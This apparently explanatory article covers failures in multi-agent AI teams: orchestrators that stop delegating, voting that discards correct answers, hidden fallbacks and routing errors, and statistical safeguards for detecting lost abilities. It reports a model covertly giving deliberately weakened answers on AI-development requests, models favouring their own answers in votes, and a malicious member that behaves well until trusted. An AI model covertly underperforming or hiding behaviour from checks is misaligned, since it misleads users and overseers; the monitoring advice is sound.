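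An orchestrator can stop delegating before it learns to delegate well. Suppose that early in training it solves 50% of tasks alone but only 40% when it delegates, because it still divides them badly. If the reward depends only on results, it learns to work alone, even if practice would have raised its success with delegation to 70%. Like the specialist with a low weight, it never collects the evidence that would change the decision.

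Kimi's developers added two temporary bonuses to the reward:

reward = *λ*₁ × *r*(parallel) + *λ*₂ × *r*(finish) + *r*(performance)

The performance term scores the final result, and the parallel term rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents. In the example above, a bonus of 0.2 would make delegating worth 0.6 on average, compared with 0.5 for working alone, so the orchestrator would keep practicing delegation.

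That bonus alone would encourage the opposite fault, which the report calls "spurious parallelism". The orchestrator could get the bonus by creating many subagents without meaningfully dividing the work. The finish term therefore rewards subtasks that subagents complete. Both *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ fall to zero during training, so that eventually the reward depends only on the result.

The developers also limited the number of critical steps, which are the orchestrator's steps plus the steps of the slowest subagent at each stage. If the orchestrator takes one step and three subagents then take 10, 12 and 20, the total is 21. Adding a fourth subagent lowers the total only if it shortens the longest job.

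In the published training curves, parallelism rises along with accuracy, so this orchestrator did not collapse. Zhang warns that collapse can return as the bonuses shrink, and recommends reducing them in stages. On broad web searches, Kimi K2.5 with subagents scored 79.0 for the items it found, against 72.8 for a single agent, and worked up to 4.5 times as fast. An orchestrator that stopped delegating would lose those advantages but still return reasonable answers.

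When teams that don't train their own models change a prompt or a model, the orchestrator can stop delegating to subagents. Teams can detect this by tracking the number of subagents per task. To detect excessive delegation, Zhang suggests measuring useful-agent utilization, the share of subagents' actions that are relevant to the task.

### Correct answers lost in aggregation

*Beyond the Strongest LLM* (Tian, Zhang et al., 2025) tested a team of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which proposed answers, read one another's and voted. On 95.5% of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond, at least one member was right, but the team was right on only 87.4%. The team therefore rejected a member's correct answer on 16 questions. On about five of these, two or more members had been right.

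Chen and colleagues treat this gap of eight percentage points as accuracy that better orchestration could recover. Some of it is probably luck, because GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice test. If four members guessed independently among four options, at least one would be right 68% of the time, and no orchestrator could tell which. The eight points are therefore an upper limit on the recoverable accuracy.

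In one case, the question was how many of six stars a telescope instrument could detect. Claude, the weakest member overall, found that one star was bright enough to overload the detector. The other three missed this, and the team chose Gemini's wrong answer because its analysis seemed the most thorough.

The team's advantage over its best member was also small. Gemini alone scored 85.9%, with three fewer correct answers than the team, a difference well within chance. On MuSR, a test of reasoning about stories, the team scored 68.3% and Gemini 69.6%, again too close to distinguish.

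Showing members who wrote each answer made the voting less balanced. GPT-5 voted for its own answer 88% of the time, up from 81%, and its share of the winning answers rose from 30% to 41%, while Claude and Grok won less often. Ties rose from 14% to 23% of questions. Showing the votes so far led members to follow the first vote. The answer that received it won 68% of the time, up from 54%. An orchestrator should hide authors' names and earlier votes from the members. The program that counts the votes can still apply each member's weight.

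### Fallbacks that users cannot see

*A postmortem of three recent issues*, which Anthropic published in September 2025, explains why some users had been getting worse answers from Claude. One of the causes it describes was a routing error. From August 5, 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers meant for much longer contexts. A routine change to load balancing then made the error more common, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of requests.

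About 30% of the people using Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The routing was "sticky", so their next messages were likely to go there too. The average rate therefore understated the problem for the affected users, who received no error or notice. Other users saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints look contradictory.

Anthropic's tests missed the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read. The company has since developed more sensitive tests and said it would run them continuously on the systems that serve users.

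A similar problem arose in spring 2026. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) describes three product changes that affected different users at different times. One lowered the default amount of reasoning. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls*, internal tests of that change had shown only slightly worse results on most tasks. Users soon complained, and Anthropic reversed it after about a month. A change that has little effect on most tasks can still do serious harm to performance on those that need the most reasoning.

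When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, its safety filters deliberately sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. They did the same with attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities by training on its answers. Users received a notice each time the answering model changed, which happened in less than 5% of sessions.

Unlike the others, a fourth safeguard had Fable 5 itself give deliberately weakened answers to requests about developing advanced AI models, without the user being able to tell. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic had disclosed this in a paragraph of a 319-page document and expected it to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers objected within hours, and Anthropic apologized and made the safeguard visible.

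| Case | Who or what answered | What users could see |
|---|---|---|
| Routing error, August–September 2025 | Sonnet 4 on the wrong servers | Only worse answers |
| Less reasoning in Claude Code, March–April 2026 | The same model with a lower setting | Worse answers, with symptoms that varied between users |
| Fable 5 on cybersecurity, biology and chemistry | Opus 4.8 | A notice, and a label naming the model |
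| Fable 5 on AI development, at launch | Fable 5, deliberately weakened | Nothing |
| Fable 5 on AI development, after the change | Opus 4.8 | A notice each time |

In a statement that Willison (2026) quotes, Anthropic said it hid the safeguard because people can probe visible safeguards, so these take longer to make robust, while hidden ones can be narrower and flag fewer harmless requests. The company concluded that hiding it had been "the wrong tradeoff."

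A notice in an app may not reach an orchestrator. Developers who call Fable 5 through Anthropic's API have to set up a fallback themselves. Until they do, a blocked request returns a success code along with a stop reason. An orchestrator that checks only the code will treat the blocked request as finished work. The filters also read files and search results, so a subagent can trigger them by opening a web page.

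A fallback can also make members less independent. Suppose searcher C runs on Fable 5, and A and B run on Opus 4.8. If C falls back to Opus 4.8, all three searchers belong to one clone group. The orchestrator needs this information before it counts their votes.

### Why overall scores miss the loss

Losing the tax specialist lowers the success rate on 2% of tasks from 90% to 40%. If the example team normally gets 85% of all tasks right, its overall success rate falls by one percentage point, to 84%. That is ten fewer right answers a day, but the daily count varies by about 11 through chance alone.

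To detect a fall from *p*₁ to *p*₂, the operators can compare a sample from before the change with one from after it. For an 80% chance of detecting the fall and a 5% chance of an alarm when nothing has changed, each sample needs about this many tasks:

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

| What the operators compare | Change | Tasks in each sample |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks | 85% to 84% | About 20,500 |
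| All tasks, if the lost ability matters for only 1% of them | 85% to 84.5% | About 81,000 |
| Tax questions only | 90% to 40% | About a dozen |

The 20,500 tasks cover three weeks of work before the loss and three weeks after it, and someone has to check every answer. The required sample quadruples when the share of tasks that need an ability halves. For a safeguard that affects 0.03% of traffic, each sample would need at least 22 million requests, even if the safeguard made every affected answer wrong.

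A larger sample doesn't reveal the loss of the specialist if something else improves at the same time. If a new model raises success on the other 98% of tasks by one percentage point, the overall success rate stays almost the same. The operators would conclude that the upgrade had no effect, when it had raised success on most tasks and hidden the loss.

Testing tax questions separately avoids both problems. Suppose the test has 12 questions with known answers, and the team passes if it gets at least eight right. The team passes 99.6% of the time with a working specialist and 6% of the time without one.

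### Safeguards and their costs

| Safeguard | What it detects or prevents | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Usage counts per member | Members that no longer get work | Almost none |
| Scheduled test tasks for each ability | Loss of any ability on the list | Writing the questions and keeping the answers current |
| A minimum share of trial calls | Weights that never recover | Worse answers if the member really is faulty |
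| Expiry dates on suppression | Halts that everyone has forgotten | A test or review at each date |
| A log of what is suppressed | Several small suppressions that add up | Someone has to read it |
| Comparison with the best single member | Aggregation that loses right answers | Checking a few hundred answers |
| Labeled fallbacks | Weaker answers that look normal | Complaints, and information for attackers |

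Usage counts are the easiest safeguard to run because they don't require anyone to know the right answers. With 20 tax questions a day, the specialist would go half a day without a call by chance only about once in three years. Operators should also count how often a member's answer is used in the final result, because an orchestrator can keep calling a member and discard what it returns.

Scheduled tests cover more, but only for abilities that someone has listed. At the team's usual $0.50 per task, 12 tax questions a week cost $6. Testing 20 abilities this way would take 240 tasks, or 3.4% of the weekly volume. It would also raise at least one false alarm in about 8% of weeks.

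The test should send each question both to the whole team and directly to the specialist. If the specialist passes and the team fails, the fault lies in routing or aggregation. If both fail, the specialist needs repair. The expected answers also need regular updates, or a working specialist will fail when tax rates change.

Trial calls help when test questions no longer resemble real work. Suppose the specialist has recovered, but the router sends it only 10% of tax questions. Collecting 12 answers from it takes six days, during which the searchers handle 108 questions and get 54 fewer right than the specialist would have. If the router sends it half of the questions, the trial takes just over a day and the searchers get six fewer right.

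If the specialist is still broken and gets only 10% right, it will give 3.6 fewer right answers over 12 trial questions than the searchers would, whichever share the team chooses. A larger share is therefore usually better, as long as nothing worse than a wrong answer can happen. The team can avoid this loss by having both the specialist and the searchers answer and sending the customer the searchers' version until the trial is over, but it then has to pay for the extra calls.

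Every suppression should have a log entry that lists what the system suppressed, the reason, the start and expiry dates, the fallback and the person responsible. The entry must also list the abilities that depend on the suppressed component. For example, halting searcher C removes the only independent check on A and B, which isn't obvious from the entry "one of three searchers halted".

The earlier test of whether voting beats the best single member takes little extra work for the example team, because all three searchers already answer every task. If the team does worse than its best member, aggregation is making the results worse.

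Operators can also test the system with one member left out at a time. In *ORCH* (2026), removing one of three models lowered accuracy by about three percentage points and saved only a little time and money. A member that looks redundant in the overall results, such as a tax specialist, may still supply answers that the others don't, so the test needs separate results for each kind of task.

Each answer should have a label that shows both the customer and the orchestrator which agent produced it. For example, a label might read "Answered by a general searcher because the tax specialist was unavailable." Some customers will ask for a second answer, which takes time but also lets the operators see that the fallback is in use. Where a filter protects against attackers, the label can show that the filter acted without describing what triggered it.

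Even a visible filter affects harmless work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* reports that a stricter cybersecurity filter blocked a known attack technique more than 99% of the time but flagged more harmless requests during routine coding. A team that runs on such a model should repeat its ability tests whenever the provider changes a filter, as it would after changing the model.

### Restoring a member safely

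These safeguards all make a suppressed member more likely to return, but some members should stay suppressed. Accuracy tests are good at keeping out members that often give wrong answers. A specialist that gets 20% of tax questions right passes the 12-question test less than once in a thousand attempts.

A specialist that gets 40% right passes 6% of the time. It does no worse than the searchers, but if it passes, the operators will think the ability is back. If it takes the test every week, it has a 51% chance of passing at least once in 12 weeks. Requiring two passes in a row reduces its chance of passing to 0.3% for each pair of tests, and a healthy specialist still passes both 99% of the time.

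Some faults don't show up in the test questions. A specialist that answers well may still pass customers' data to an outside service, and a malicious member can behave well until it regains its weight. An expired suppression should therefore lead to a check that fits the original reason:

| Reason for the suppression | When it expires | What happens then |
|---|---|---|
| Timeouts | After minutes | A trial call |
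| Wrong answers | After a day | Two tests in a row, then a growing share of real tasks |
| Low weight from a short record | After a week | More trial calls |
| An unauthorized action or a data leak | On a fixed review date | A person decides, and the member stays halted until then |

How sure operators must be that a member is healthy before restoring it depends on how much harm each mistake would do. If restoring a healthy member gains *G* and restoring a faulty one loses *L*, restoring it is worthwhile when the chance that it is healthy exceeds *L*/(*G* + *L*). Compared with the searchers, a healthy specialist gains 0.5 right answers per question and a faulty one that gets 10% right loses 0.3, so the operators should restore the specialist if the chance that it is healthy is above about 38%. If a faulty member could do 100 times as much harm as a healthy one does good, they need to be 99%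 sure.

Removing an old suppression can also expose a fault it was hiding. In December 2024, Anthropic's engineers found that Claude sometimes dropped the most likely next token on one type of chip, and they added a workaround. They removed it in August 2025 because they believed they had fixed the cause. The removal exposed a deeper error in the method for finding the most likely tokens, which sometimes gave completely wrong results. This error was another of the three problems behind that summer's complaints. It appeared only in certain configurations, and the same request could work once and fail the next time.

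A single successful trial would not have caught such a fault. When operators lift an old suppression, they should lift it for a small share of tasks first, change nothing else at the same time, and keep the old setting ready to restore. They should also record the date so that they can connect later complaints to the change.
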